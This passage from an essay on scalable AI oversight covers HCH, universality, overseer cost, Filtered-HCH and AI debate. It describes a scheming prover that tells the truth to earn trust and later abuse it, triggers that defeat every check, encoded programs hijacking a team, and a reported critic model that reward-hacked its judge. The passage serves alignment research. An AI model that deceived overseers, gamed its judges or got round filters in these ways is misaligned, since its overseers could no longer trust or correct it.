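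Christiano now bets on something close to Shimi's conjecture. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he writes that all computational phenomena very likely have good explanations. This is compatible with what he wrote in 2019, because the explanations ARC is looking for need not be human-readable. His second bet is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. Mathematicians have found thousands of surprising patterns by hand and reliably explained them the same way, so he hopes that the training methods that find complex behaviour in neural networks can also find its explanation. He puts the chance of this at less than 50%. Universality needs something similar if overseers are to run on a practical amount of computation. Even if a good explanation of a particular program exists, reverse-engineering the program may take too much computation.

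ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) shows how hard this can be for very small programs found by training. One family of networks reads a list of numbers and reports the position of the second largest. ARC treats an explanation as a way to estimate a network's accuracy from its weights, without assuming that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. For a network with 10 parameters and two input numbers, ARC's researchers calculated in a handful of operations that it errs about once in 13,000 tries. Random sampling would have needed tens of thousands of trials to produce an equally good estimate. The researchers also more or less understand a network with 32 parameters.

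The researchers do not fully understand the next model they studied closely, which has 432 parameters, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. They found partial translations for five of its 16 internal units, and these are bridging hypotheses of the kind Christiano described. One unit roughly stores the largest of the earlier numbers, or zero if none of them is positive, and another stores how far the latest number exceeds that value. Most of the other eleven units have denser connections that are harder to interpret.

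The researchers used what they had learned to build a better network by hand, which is right 99% of the time. They could not match most of the trained network's units to those in their own, and they still could not say how the trained network did the task. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate the trained network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as by running it on random examples.

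## A theorem prover that reasons like Ramanujan

The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 results, most of them identities and equations, in his short life. He credited his ability to his family goddess and described visions of scrolls covered in mathematics. Other mathematicians have since proved nearly all of his claims.

In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019), Alex Zhu imagined an AI theorem prover that reasons as Ramanujan did. If HCH is universal, it has to dominate this prover. But the people in HCH work by breaking questions into smaller ones and answering them in words. Zhu accepted that they could check Ramanujan's results this way, but he had no idea why this method should let them reproduce the intuition behind them. As far as he knew, no mathematician since Ramanujan had reasoned in the same style.

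### The puzzle of the house numbers

Zhu quotes a story about Ramanujan and a puzzle. A street has between 50 and 500 houses, numbered 1 to n, and the numbers to the left of house x have the same sum as those to its right. The task is to find n and x. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on) that solved the puzzle for streets of every length. He said he knew at once that the answer was a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and the answer came to mind.

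The solution in the given range is n = 288 and x = 204. Anyone who can multiply can check it, because the numbers from 1 to 203 add up to 20,706, and so do the numbers from 205 to 288. With some algebra one can also see why a continued fraction helps. The condition on the two totals simplifies to

(2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1

so (2n + 1)/2x must be very close to the square root of 2. The continued fraction for that root gives the approximations 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169 and 577/408. Every second one, starting with 3/2, satisfies the equation. From 577/408 we get 2n + 1 = 577 and 2x = 408, which is the solution above.

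A team in HCH could divide up all of these steps. The steps show why the continued fraction works, but not how Ramanujan knew to try one. Zhu thought universality required HCH to reproduce that kind of insight, though he acknowledged that he might have misunderstood.

### What reverse engineering might cost

Wei Dai guessed that HCH would have to reverse-engineer the prover to learn how and why it succeeds, and then reason the same way. He found this plausible but did not see why HCH could do it quickly. The prover's algorithms might be opaque and convoluted, and HCH might need new theory to explain them. For instance, the prover might choose which proofs to try using an approximate solution to the problem of logical uncertainty. This is the problem of how confident to be in a mathematical statement that one has neither proved nor refuted. HCH might then need a good theory of logical uncertainty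 before it could recognise what the prover was doing.

Dai concluded that the cost of reverse engineering could easily grow faster than linearly with the size of the computation, and perhaps faster than any polynomial. Suppose the prover takes N steps on each attempt at a theorem, and a developer is willing to add 10% to the cost of those attempts during training to pay for oversight. The share of attempts that the overseer can judge depends on how its own cost grows:

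| Steps per attempt (N) | Share judged if the overseer needs 2N steps | Share judged if it needs N² steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 20 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 billion | 1 in 20 | 1 in 10 billion |

If the number of steps the overseer needs to judge an attempt grows linearly with the number the prover takes, the developer can build a much larger prover and still judge the same share of its attempts. If it grows quadratically, that share falls to a thousandth when the prover takes a thousand times as many steps. If it instead doubled with every extra step the prover took, which is faster than any polynomial, judging one attempt of 1,000 steps would take the overseer a 302-digit number of steps.

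The finished prover can run without the overseer, so oversight adds computation only during training, and a user needs just N steps per theorem. If the overseer also had to check every attempt in use, the linear overseer would triple the computation per theorem, and the quadratic one would make the system more than ten times slower on any attempt longer than nine steps.

In 2018 Yudkowsky told Christiano that he could take seriously a safe system with a slowdown of around 20 to 1, but not a million to 1. Christiano agreed that a million to 1 was too much, and wrote that even a tenfold slowdown was "almost totally doomed". By that standard, the linear overseer is acceptable even if it checks every theorem, but the quadratic overseer is acceptable only if it has to judge just a small sample during training and isn't needed afterwards.

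A small sample may not be enough, because the lookup table example suggested that an overseer sometimes has to dominate the whole training process. If the prover makes a billion attempts of a million steps each, training takes at least 10¹⁵ steps. Overseeing all of it would take 2 × 10¹⁵ steps if the overseer's computation grows linearly and 10³⁰ if it grows quadratically. The latter is as much computation as a million billion such training runs. HCH might save a lot of computation by reusing what it learns, since an explanation of how the prover chooses proofs should help with the next theorem too. But HCH would have to update the explanation as training changes the prover.

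A commenter in the same discussion pointed out an odd consequence of complete understanding. If training makes small local adjustments to a model, and the overseer understands everything the model does, the overseer is in effect programming the model by hand from a random starting point. Ordinary programming could probably do this much more efficiently. The commenter suggested that machine learning might matter less to iterated amplification than it first appears, or that future training might go beyond local adjustments. Otherwise, researchers would need a way to make the process safe without the overseer understanding everything in the model.

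### Trusting an intuition because it works

Christiano's position is closest to that last possibility. In a 2019 exchange with Dai, he wrote that a universal reasoner may use an intuition "because it works". HCH can therefore take theorems and proofs from the prover, check the proofs, and use the results without learning to think like Ramanujan. HCH must do more only if the intuition also reflects facts that HCH cannot confirm from the historical data that led it to trust the intuition.

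His example of linear regression shows the difference. Suppose a regression on past sales finds that each extra square metre adds €3,000 to the price of a flat. The result is just a slope and a starting value, and the user knows both. So a system can be far better than its overseer at finding an answer without having any knowledge that the overseer lacks.

Dai asked whether this meant that the overseer only had to make sure the model was not doing something malign. Christiano said that the overseer must understand what facts the model knows. That standard doesn't depend on anyone's idea of what counts as malign, and it requires less than a full understanding of the model. His answer removes part of Dai's worry about how much work HCH must do, because HCH no longer has to reconstruct the prover's whole method. It leaves open how much work it takes to find out what the prover knows, and that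 work could also grow faster than linearly.

Ramanujan's intuition went beyond what he or anyone else could prove at the time. Suppose HCH comes to trust the prover by checking its proofs, and the same intuition then suggests a formula that nobody can prove or test. Christiano thinks HCH can often still use ordinary Bayesian reasoning here, by checking whether the prover's past statements were true and extending that record to the new formula. This is justified if "the prover outputs true statements" was more probable to begin with than "the prover outputs true statements only in the cases I can check".

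Ramanujan's notebooks show that such trust can be justified. In 2011 and 2012, researchers were still finding that his passing comments about "simple properties" and "similar outputs" were deep results in number theory that nobody had suspected for nearly a century. Someone who had trusted those comments because his other claims kept turning out to be true would have been right.

The hard case for Christiano is a consequentialist process, which chooses its outputs for their effects. A prover of this kind could output true statements to earn people's trust, planning to exploit that trust later. Its record would be perfect, and its theorems would not reveal the plan. To dominate this prover, HCH has to know what is going on inside it. Christiano acknowledged a lot of fuzziness here and called it one of the big research questions for whether universality is possible at all.

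### The probability left over

Dai objected that it isn't safe to rely on one hypothesis merely being more probable than the other. The two hypotheses make the same predictions about every case HCH can check, so their relative odds never change. Suppose "the prover outputs true statements" starts with a probability of 1% and "the prover outputs true statements only in the cases I can check" starts with 0.9%. If the evidence rules out every other hypothesis, the second ends up at 0.9/1.9, or about 47%. Dai thought HCH might need to make this probability negligible, especially in an iterated scheme that relies on such judgements many times.

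If each judgement independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in 100 judgements is 63%. If the chance of error per judgement is one in a million, the total risk falls to about 0.01%. If every extra bit in a hypothesis halves its initial probability, as in the matrix program example, the trustworthy hypothesis must be about 20 bits shorter for HCH to reach one in a million. Christiano's condition does not ensure a gap that large.

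Christiano asked where Dai's figure of almost 50% came from. It is the worst case his condition allows, and the real figure could be far lower. Christiano also replied that a process that is truthful only in the cases someone checks is probably not catastrophic unless it optimises to make the system fail. A prover whose intuition is just unreliable outside the cases people can check will waste some of their time on false conjectures, whereas one that is trying to exploit their trust will look for the false statement that does the most damage.

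This reply makes most of the leftover probability less alarming, but preferring simple hypotheses protects HCH least in the most important case, a prover that wants to gain trust and later abuse it. If a prover has no goals, the hypothesis that it is truthful only when someone can check needs an extra condition, which makes the hypothesis longer and less probable. The hypothesis of a scheming prover doesn't need that condition, because telling the truth under inspection follows from what the prover wants. HCH therefore can't rely on its priors to dismiss a scheming prover. It has to look for the scheme inside the prover, which again raises Dai's question about how much work reverse engineering takes.

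### Learning Go by playing

Zhu was asking about an exceptional mathematician, but in a 2018 discussion of Zhu's FAQ, Yudkowsky had already made a broader claim about ordinary thinking. He argued that people are generally intelligent because of mental steps below the level of words, and that a stream of verbal reasoning or a written debate leaves these steps out. His example was a person of average intelligence who can reason aloud about Go but cannot learn from the experience of playing it. He argued that this person is not a complete general intelligence, even given any reasonable amount of time to think.

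An overseer checking a system's thinking one step at a time must then be able to inspect a step like "learn an intuition for Go by playing Go". They must judge whether it has the properties that, combined across many steps, make the whole system intelligent, aligned and corrigible (open to human correction). Yudkowsky thinks this is the same problem as building an aligned AI, because anyone who could recognise the right properties could use that knowledge to build the system directly. He compared the recursive approach to making an aeroplane by joining birds into a platform, then joining the platforms into bigger ones. In his analogy, the birds don't help, because making an aeroplane requires an understanding of aerodynamics, and anyone who has that understanding can build one without birds.

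Christiano responded that only some kinds of work have to be redone at every scale. For example, a cryptography library that works at any level of security takes a while to write, and the first few attempts to scale it up take extra work. After that, its users can keep their messages safe from faster computers by running the same algorithms with larger security settings. He thought there was more than a one in three chance that alignment would scale like this, and believed Yudkowsky put the chance below one in ten. He also denied that his approach had to work on the first try, since researchers could do many experiments on smaller systems whose failure would not be catastrophic.

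This answers the analogy with birds better than it answers the example of Go. It explains why a method that works on small systems might keep working on large ones. But there must first be a method for inspecting steps that people cannot put into words, and good cryptography is not much evidence that one exists.

Christiano's rule about trusting intuitions, stated the following year, suggests a more direct reply. An overseer could let a system learn Go by playing, and use its judgement of a position because such judgements have won games. The overseer would need to know what other facts the learned intuition contains, but not what makes it good at Go. Similarly, an auditor can discover that a company is hiding debts without being able to run the company. If inspection only has to achieve universality, Yudkowsky's claim that it amounts to solving alignment seems too strong.

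His point about words is harder to answer. HCH has to express what it knows in language, and a system that has played millions of games may have learned things about the board that no player has a name for. An overseer would need to invent descriptions for them, which is again the problem of finding a bridging hypothesis.

### Rejecting what the overseer cannot follow

A commenter on Zhu's post suggested a weaker requirement. If a computation takes N steps, the overseer gets kN steps to understand it, for some fixed k, and labels it problematic if that isn't enough. The commenter meant this for a scheme that filters what the people inside HCH see, and did not think Christiano was arguing for this version.

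If k is 2, the rule limits the overseer to twice the computation the prover uses, and a prover too convoluted to understand within that limit fails the test. But if Dai is right about how much computation reverse engineering takes, most useful computations would fail it. An overseer that needs N² steps to understand an N-step computation, and may use only 2N, can approve nothing longer than two steps. Raising k to 1,000 would let it approve computations of up to 1,000 steps, but checking them could take up to a thousand times as many steps as running them.

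In mathematics, the loss would be smaller than this suggests. HCH could refuse to treat the prover's intuition as evidence and still accept any theorem whose proof passes a proof checker. It would give up the conjectures that come without proofs. The accepted theorems would be true, though even a correct proof could do harm in some other way, as in Yudkowsky's example of a Rubik's Cube program that also sends phone signals.

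Most work has no equivalent of a proof checker. In Christiano's particle accelerator example, an overseer who rejects the physics has to reject the design too. The rule makes sense where a simpler, more transparent alternative is nearly as good. But using it as a general reply to the search-necessity objection means accepting that the team stays weak, which is one of the two outcomes critics predicted.

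### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, an AI model at OpenAI settled a famous question in theoretical computer science, and people then had to make sense of the answer. The question concerns 3-SAT, a problem that can be described with n switches and a list of rules. Each rule names a position for each of three switches, and it holds if at least one of them is in its named position. The task is to decide whether some setting of the switches makes every rule hold. Trying all the settings can take 2ⁿ attempts, a number that doubles with every extra switch.

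In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth. More precisely, there is some constant c greater than 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2 to the power cn steps. Lance Fortnow explains on the blog Computational Complexity, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), that OpenAI's algorithm has an exponent that grows roughly as

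n × log log n / √(log n)

The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n increases. For any constant c, the exponent therefore eventually drops below cn, so the hypothesis is false. OpenAI also released a version of the proof in Lean, a system in which a computer checks every step. Anthropic later released its own paper.

The original argument was hard to read. In *China Science Daily*, Xu Yue's *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (2026) quotes Impagliazzo calling the first version OpenAI sent "completely unreadable". He was working with Paturi and the MIT computer scientist Ryan Williams to understand and verify the result, and the team produced a clearer version before the public release. Within days of the announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted their own proofs, which aimed for simplicity instead of the best possible speed. Fortnow recommends O'Donnell's to anyone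 who wants to understand the result.

Other researchers soon built on it. Computer scientists had used the hypothesis to argue that hundreds of other problems are hard. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) showed in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* how to keep the usual form of these arguments using an older, weaker assumption that remains plausible.

This history supports Zhu's view that people can check results they could not have found. It is also mildly encouraging about how much work explanation takes, since a few experts needed only days to simplify an argument that was unreadable at first. But they were explaining an algorithm that came with a proof. Dai was worried about the effort of reverse-engineering the model that found it, which nobody had to do here.

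Even someone who has checked every step of a proof may not understand it. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls that as a graduate student in 1985 he spent many hours on a manuscript by Johan Håstad, until he felt he had checked every step. His adviser, Michael Sipser, then asked for the intuition behind the proof, and Fortnow "had nothing". He really understood the result only years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof.

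A good explanation of a proof may leave out how anyone came up with it. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* quotes the mathematician Timothy Gowers as saying that AI models learn from "tidied up proofs that hide the thought processes of their discoverers". Mathematicians seldom publish their failed attempts. O'Donnell's and Kintali's simplified proofs make the algorithm clearer but don't record what the model tried first, or why it gave up on some ideas and pursued others.

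The algorithm's eventual advantage over exhaustive search is also an unusually clear example of a fact that no record of past success could confirm. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's settings that the version with the best bound tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has 39,457 digits, so no computer could hold an input large enough to show the improvement. People can believe in the improvement because they have a proof, but testing the algorithm would never have given them a reason to.

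HCH would have no such proof to rely on if the model had learned something else during its search, such as what kinds of errors reviewers tend to overlook. Lean checks whether the theorem follows from the axioms of mathematics, and the result would be the same whatever else the model knew. According to Xu, the team now plans to write a fully human-readable proof, hold an online review before the end of 2026 and meet in person in 2027. A readable proof would let many more people understand the algorithm, but they could follow every line without learning how the model found it.

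## Harmful selection among the people inside HCH

So far, HCH has been the overseer of a dangerous search happening outside it. But HCH is itself an enormous computation, and a harmful search could develop inside it without anyone setting one up.

Christiano considered a tree of 10¹⁰⁰ people who read one another's answers and repeat some ideas more often than others. In a tree this large, he expects selection among ideas to be much stronger than the natural selection that produced humans. Natural selection produced creatures with their own goals, and he worries that selection among ideas could do the same.

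### How an idea could spread upwards

A critic of schemes that split problems among many people described how harmful selection might happen. Someone far down the tree ignores the question and replies with a claim that the person at the top supposedly needs to hear urgently, along with an argument for it. If the argument is persuasive, the reader passes the message up the tree, whether or not the claim is true. Further up, such messages compete, and the most persuasive ones get through.

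Suppose each person reads the answers to ten subquestions and the tree has about 100 levels. Each person then has ten chances to receive a stray message. If readers pass it on one time in 20, it becomes half as common with each level and soon disappears, but if they pass it on one time in five, it becomes twice as common. Even if such a message starts in one answer in a billion and nobody intends to spread it, it will be in a large share of the answers after about 30 levels.

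Wei Dai doubted that the failures of human institutions are good evidence about HCH. He thought institutions fail largely because their members have different interests, whereas the people in HCH are copies of one person. The critic replied that selection happens regardless of what people intend. He added that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who still had plenty of trouble coordinating, even though they mostly shared a goal.

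Another participant in these discussions pointed out that an idea can last through many levels only if it repairs itself when people copy it imperfectly. A pattern of flashing lights that brainwashes the viewer into passing it on would do badly, because a slightly wrong copy would probably not work. This makes the strangest attacks less likely to evolve, but it is less reassuring about persuasive arguments, which can survive rewording.

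A harmful search can also start with sensible questions. In Christiano's example, someone in the tree asks what the user wants, gets a description of the user's values, and then asks which behaviour is best according to those values. The second question starts a search for whatever scores highest on a description that may be wrong. Christiano thought good sense alone would not prevent this, and that people would have to understand which kinds of optimisation to avoid.

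### Safe parts and a harmful whole

One precaution is to limit what each person sees. Christiano imagined an overseer who answers only the billion or so most common queries, each simple enough to handle safely. Testers could look for queries that make this person misbehave. Christiano estimated that ten people each writing a query every 30 seconds would produce about two million a year. He thought that by favouring suspicious queries, they could learn as much as from a much larger random sample. He felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million random queries would contain no attack, and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰.

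Testers could then record the answers in a giant table, and HCH would consist only of lookups in it. Every entry might be harmless, but *Towards formalizing universality* warns that a team may behave badly on exotic inputs even if no member ever sees one.

In 2018, a commenter, eric_langlois, described how this could happen, and won $3,000 of the $10,000 that Christiano had offered in *Prize for probable problems* for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. He argued that a team like this is probably Turing complete, meaning that with enough people it can carry out any computation. One message could hold the contents of a computer's memory, and another could record which part of the memory to change next. If somebody gives the team a document that encodes a program, the team might end up running it, even though each member has only copied a symbol or looked up a rule.

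Langlois pointed out that systems become Turing complete by accident very easily. Attackers already exploit this through return-oriented programming, making a computer run fragments of its existing code in a new order without adding any of their own. Saunders added that limiting what each person sees may make such an attack harder to notice. The limit protects each member, but it may leave nobody with enough information to tell what the team is doing.

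### Filtering every answer

Christiano's proposal is to have HCH check its own work. In the resulting system, Filtered-HCH, every answer has to pass a filter before anyone else in the tree can use it:

1. A person answers a question with help from smaller copies of Filtered-HCH, and the system keeps a transcript of all the questions, subquestions and answers.
2. Filtered-HCH looks for the best argument that the transcript is harmful.
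3. Filtered-HCH judges, in light of that argument, whether to treat the transcript as harmful. It does this three times.
4. If at least two of the three judgements find harm, the system returns a blank, written ⟂. Otherwise it returns the answer.

The people who produce an answer trust the subanswers they receive, but the people who check it treat the same transcript as untrusted. Each call must have a smaller budget than the call that made it, or the answering and checking would never end. The calls at the bottom are too small to filter, so they have to be safe already.

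Suppose a harmful process in the tree has learned that readers stop checking a report once they see a small mistake acknowledged in it, so it adds a trivial confession to a false report. A filter that looks only for signs of dishonesty may count the confession in the report's favour. But a universal filter would know whatever the process "knows", including why the confession works, and could give the judges that explanation as its argument that the report is harmful.

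A filter with a good detection rate could stop an idea that does not adapt. In the earlier example, the message doubled its frequency with each level, so it would die out if a filter caught more than half the copies at every level. But messages vary, and those that get past the filter spread, so the filter itself selects for whatever it misses. This is a strong reason to want a universal filter and not just one with a good detection rate.

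It also exposes a gap in the argument. An idea can become persuasive because thousands of less persuasive versions died out, without any person or process working out why it persuades. Then there may be no knowledge of the attack for the filter to match, as with the trigger that training leaves behind by accident. *Towards formalizing universality* counts selection among ideas in a large group as a possible source of "beliefs", and Christiano wants a universal overseer to dominate those too. Whether that covers an idea nobody understands depends on which ascriptions are reasonable.

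### What three checks can do

Christiano once illustrated random failure by supposing that, on one day in a million, he might feel an irresistible urge to do harm. Suppose an HCH computation likewise turns harmful with probability ε = 10⁻⁶, whatever the question. Suppose also that a check costs k = 10 times as much as the computation it examines. More work gives more opportunities to go wrong, so each check fails with probability of about

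kε = 10 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁵

A harmful answer gets through if at least two of the three checks fail. There are three possible pairs, so if the failures are independent the probability is about

3 × (10⁻⁵)² = 3 × 10⁻¹⁰

This figure is cautious because it assumes the answer is harmful to begin with, and it is still more than 3,000 times smaller than ε. But the filter helps only if ε is low. If ε were 1%, each check would fail 10% of the time and the majority would fail 2.8% of the time, which is worse than the 1% the filter was meant to reduce.

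The calculation also assumes that the system repeats the search for an argument each time it repeats the judgement. If all three judges rely on a single search, that search can fail with probability 10⁻⁵, and all three may then see a useless argument and approve the answer, even though they are honest.

Voting works better here than in Christiano's earlier scheme for making a group more reliable, in which three agents each proposed an action and then voted on the proposals. If there are 99 good proposals and one bad one, a vote may do no better than a random choice when the agents cannot agree on which are good. Honest checkers can agree more easily on whether a transcript is harmful, because that is a yes-or-no question.

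### When one input defeats every check

A reader of the earlier scheme asked what would cause failures that do not depend on the input, since one would expect an agent to fail in response to something in particular. Christiano also gives an example of a failure triggered by a particular input, in which an agent behaves well until it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". If the phrase is in the transcript, all three checks read it and fail.

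Suppose this happens with one transcript in 100,000. Each check still fails with probability 10⁻⁵, but now the checks fail together, so the majority also fails with probability 10⁻⁵ and voting doesn't help. An attacker who knows the phrase can include it every time. If an input makes each check fail with probability 90%, voting raises the chance of failure to about 97%.

The checkers could avoid reading the whole transcript. In an approach Christiano called meta-execution, one person sees a single word and answers questions about it, while others work out what the sentence means without seeing its text. They can also vary their wording at random, so that an attacker cannot force them to think of the fatal phrase. Christiano later concluded that meta-execution could not work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible. Saunders's point also applies, because checkers who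 see only fragments may miss an attack spread across many fragments.

In the harder case, particular inputs reliably cause failure. Here the proposal relies on the people in HCH being well-intentioned, so that a harmful process has to run on top of them, as a program runs on a computer. Christiano hopes that only a small part of the whole computation can then be harmful, and that a small instance of Filtered-HCH can detect it. This instance would have too few people to run the harmful process, so the process could not take it over.

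In his summary of the proposal, Shah wrote that he did not understand the post well and would not give an opinion on it. He found this part especially unclear and wanted a concrete example of harmful optimisation running on top of people who see only safe inputs. Langlois's encoded program is such an example. If the program needs 1,000 people to run, 500 people checking the team's work cannot run it, but they might notice that the team has started to follow instructions from a document it was supposed to summarise.

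### Hayes's filter as risk analysis

In December 2021 Maggie Hayes reconstructed the filter in *Universality and the “Filter”*, written under Hubinger's guidance. Hayes objected that Christiano's definition uses "belief" some 60 times to mean several different things. The reconstruction instead describes a system by its actions and a list of "action-shaping intelligible information", facts stated as sentences. For example, if a program deletes a log because the log would reveal a theft, the list includes "the log would reveal a theft".

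A sentence belongs on the list only if it helped cause the action, since otherwise the list could include any fact. Hayes acknowledges that this requires a theory of causation but does not supply one. The new terms separate what a system does from the information behind it, but somebody still has to decide which sentences describe what happened inside a network, which is much the same problem as deciding which ascriptions are reasonable.

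Hayes explains the filter with a parable. An HCH team has improved social welfare for a decade, judging its work by its own measures. It then proposes turning everyone's skin blue, which scores higher than any of its earlier proposals. A human board finds the idea odd but approves it because it trusts the team's record. Before anyone stops the treatment, it turns a third of the world's skin blue, harms some people's health, and destroys customs that matter to many more.

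In a second version, two computations called Info and Trouble examine the plan. Info searches for the most useful ways to find out whether the plan is harmful, using world health data and people's writing about changes to their bodies. Trouble evaluates the plan by those methods. The two computations find it dangerous, and the team stops after turning its fourth person blue. Hayes compares this to regulators' drug testing, which became stricter after thalidomide, a treatment for nausea in pregnancy, caused severe birth defects.

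Christiano's argument concerns an attack that some part of HCH understands. The team in the parable hides nothing and doesn't know that its plan is harmful, so a filter limited to the team's knowledge would let the plan through. Hayes's filter therefore has to use outside knowledge, which makes it useful against honest mistakes but harder to build.

One commenter asked how this improved on telling human overseers to be careful, and whether it would be very expensive. Hayes wants Info and Trouble to judge better than any human board, but writes that how they could do so "remains to be seen". He credits the idea entirely to Christiano and writes of the filter, "I would barely say it exists."

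### Whether the filter can secure itself

The filter protects HCH only if it is universal, and Filtered-HCH runs the filter. If a harmful idea controls the people doing the checking, they may not report what they know. Under the definition, an overseer gets credit only for what it reports, so a corrupted filter is not universal. The safety and universality of Filtered-HCH therefore depend on each other.

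Mutual dependence of this sort is not always a fallacy, because one could test the smallest trees directly and then show that if trees of one size are safe, slightly larger ones are too. But a check takes more people than the computation it examines. If k is 10, a computation by 1,000 people needs a check by 10,000, so any proof that the smaller tree is safe would depend on the larger one already being safe. Filters have already checked the parts of the larger tree, but not how its members combine them at the end.

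Limiting what people see also brings back the difficulty of judging universality from a less informed viewpoint, which *Towards formalizing universality* says risks "begging the question".

If a small instance could detect the harm, the proof would be back in the right order, since the small tree would be safe first. But this works only if a small fragment of the attack is enough to reveal the harm. Suppose no attack can run on fewer than 1,000 people. The checking tree must then have fewer than 1,000 people, and if k is 10, it can fully understand only a fragment that involves fewer than 100. The harm has to be detectable from that fragment, which is less than a tenth of the size of the smallest possible attack.

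Langlois's encoded program may contain such a fragment, namely the moment when the team begins to treat a document as instructions. A persuasive idea that has evolved over 30 levels may not contain one, because at each level somebody reads an argument, finds it convincing and passes it on, just as they would with a sound argument.

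## Debates whose errors neither side can find

Filtered-HCH has to find the best argument that a transcript is harmful. Debate, another of Christiano's candidates for a universal overseer, makes the search for arguments a contest between two AI systems. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that the systems take turns making short statements about a question or a proposed action, up to a fixed limit. A human then judges which system gave the most true and useful information. The systems train by playing this zero-sum game against each other.

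### Why perfect debaters seemed enough

Suppose a computation C has worked out that a bridge will fail in high wind. One perfect debater argues to a judge that the bridge is safe, and another argues that it isn't. The judge doesn't have to search for anything. If C's reason is the best one available, the second debater will find and use it because it wins the debate. If the reason has a flaw, the first debater will point it out.

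Shah illustrates the saving in computation with the question of whether AI will cause a global catastrophe. One agent might approach it through mathematical theorems, another by studying neural networks, and a third by predicting how democracies will respond. Perfect optimisation selects the agent with the most important considerations without using any extra computation, so the overseer needs only about as much computation as that agent used.

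Perfect debaters can also settle arguments far too long for a judge to read. Suppose one side splits its claim into two smaller claims that together imply it, then splits one of those, and so on for 20 rounds. The full argument ends in about a million small claims. If the original claim is false, at least one of its two parts is false, and a perfect opponent always picks a false part to examine next. After the last round, the judge reads a single small claim and sees that it is false.

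In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano hoped that a debate of n rounds would dominate any fast computation with n − 1 rounds of alternation. Alternation means switching between "some" and "every". In a chess problem, for example, White wins if there is some move such that, for every reply, there is some further move that wins. Each switch adds a round.

Shah worried that the most convincing argument might convince people for the wrong reasons. The definition of universality depends on what the observer believes, so it does not exclude this. Shah thought, but was not sure, that Christiano hoped to address the problem by limiting what the judge sees and by filtering.

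Recent experiments support the worry. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that rhetorical tricks shifted human verdicts by about nine percentage points towards whichever side used them, right or wrong. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that debate did help human judges. About half began with a mistaken belief about the topic, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. But they were choosing between two answers, so even 57.6% is not far above chance.

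AI judges have similar weaknesses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, describes Google DeepMind experiments in which one model solved maths problems, a second criticised the solutions, and a third judged. Adding the critic recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by training with an AI judge instead of the correct answers. But the critic also learned to sway the judge with bold type, capital letters and talk of catastrophic flaws, and accuracy collapsed unless the researchers limited the length of its criticism.

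### Debates about physics

Debate has a second problem that remains even if the judge makes no mistakes. Barnes and Christiano reported it in *Debate update* in December 2020, after testing debate with people in every role. The debaters argued about physics problems, such as ones involving an iceberg or a ball on a string. The judges had to answer five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that they could follow an argument but not solve the problem themselves.

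Dishonest debaters avoided precise answers, so Barnes and Christiano made each side state a set of claims and then examined one claim per round. Dishonest debaters also made ambiguous statements and later chose the most convenient meaning. With AI debaters, one could save a copy of a debater when it made a statement and later ask the copy what it had meant. These debaters were people, who can't be copied, so a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered instead.

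Barnes and Christiano found no fix for what they call obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater builds a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. As far as the researchers could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had been studying. They had not systematically asked other experts to look for the errors, so the experiments don't show how often other experts would find them.

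### One false claim among a million

RSA-2048, the number whose factors triggered the dormant model, provides a simple example. A standard test shows that the number has factors without finding them, and the honest debater presents this test with a proof that it works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it.

The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which. If it always knew which half of a range contained the smaller factor, it could find that factor in about 1,000 choices. The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the proof of the test, saying that some step is wrong but it can't tell which.

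Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat a real debate, because the honest side could probably explain why failing to find a factor proves so little. They also give a general construction in formal logic. To defend a false statement F, the dishonest debater chooses a statement A that seems equally likely to be true or false, and makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

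If A is false, the first claim is false. The second is then true, since in formal logic an "if" statement is false only when its condition is true and its conclusion is false. If A is true, the first claim is true and the second is false. So exactly one claim is false, and a debater who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which.

The dishonest debater can split each claim again with a new statement, B. To defend A, it makes two claims: "if B, then A" and "if the first claim is true, then A". Splitting every claim this way produces 1,024 claims after ten rounds and 1,048,576 after 20, with only one false claim each time. An opponent who chooses at random has less than one chance in a million of reaching the false claim after 20 rounds.

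The dishonest debater picks supporting claims that would probably be true if its answer were right but have about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. After doing this repeatedly, it has usually assumed several false claims, and with enough of them it can defend almost anything.

Honest debaters sometimes need long, delicate arguments too, and the judge then sees nearly the same thing:

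| | Obfuscated argument for a false answer | Delicate argument for a true answer |
|---|---|---|
| The side making the argument | "An error is very unlikely" | "An error is very unlikely" |
| The opponent | "There is an error, but I can't find it" | "There is an error, but I can't find it" |
| Result of checking one claim | Almost always correct | Always correct |

When Barnes and Christiano tried to write out honest arguments for physics problems, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a single step to favour the honest side. They thought this was probably too much to ask.

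### Where practical debate fails

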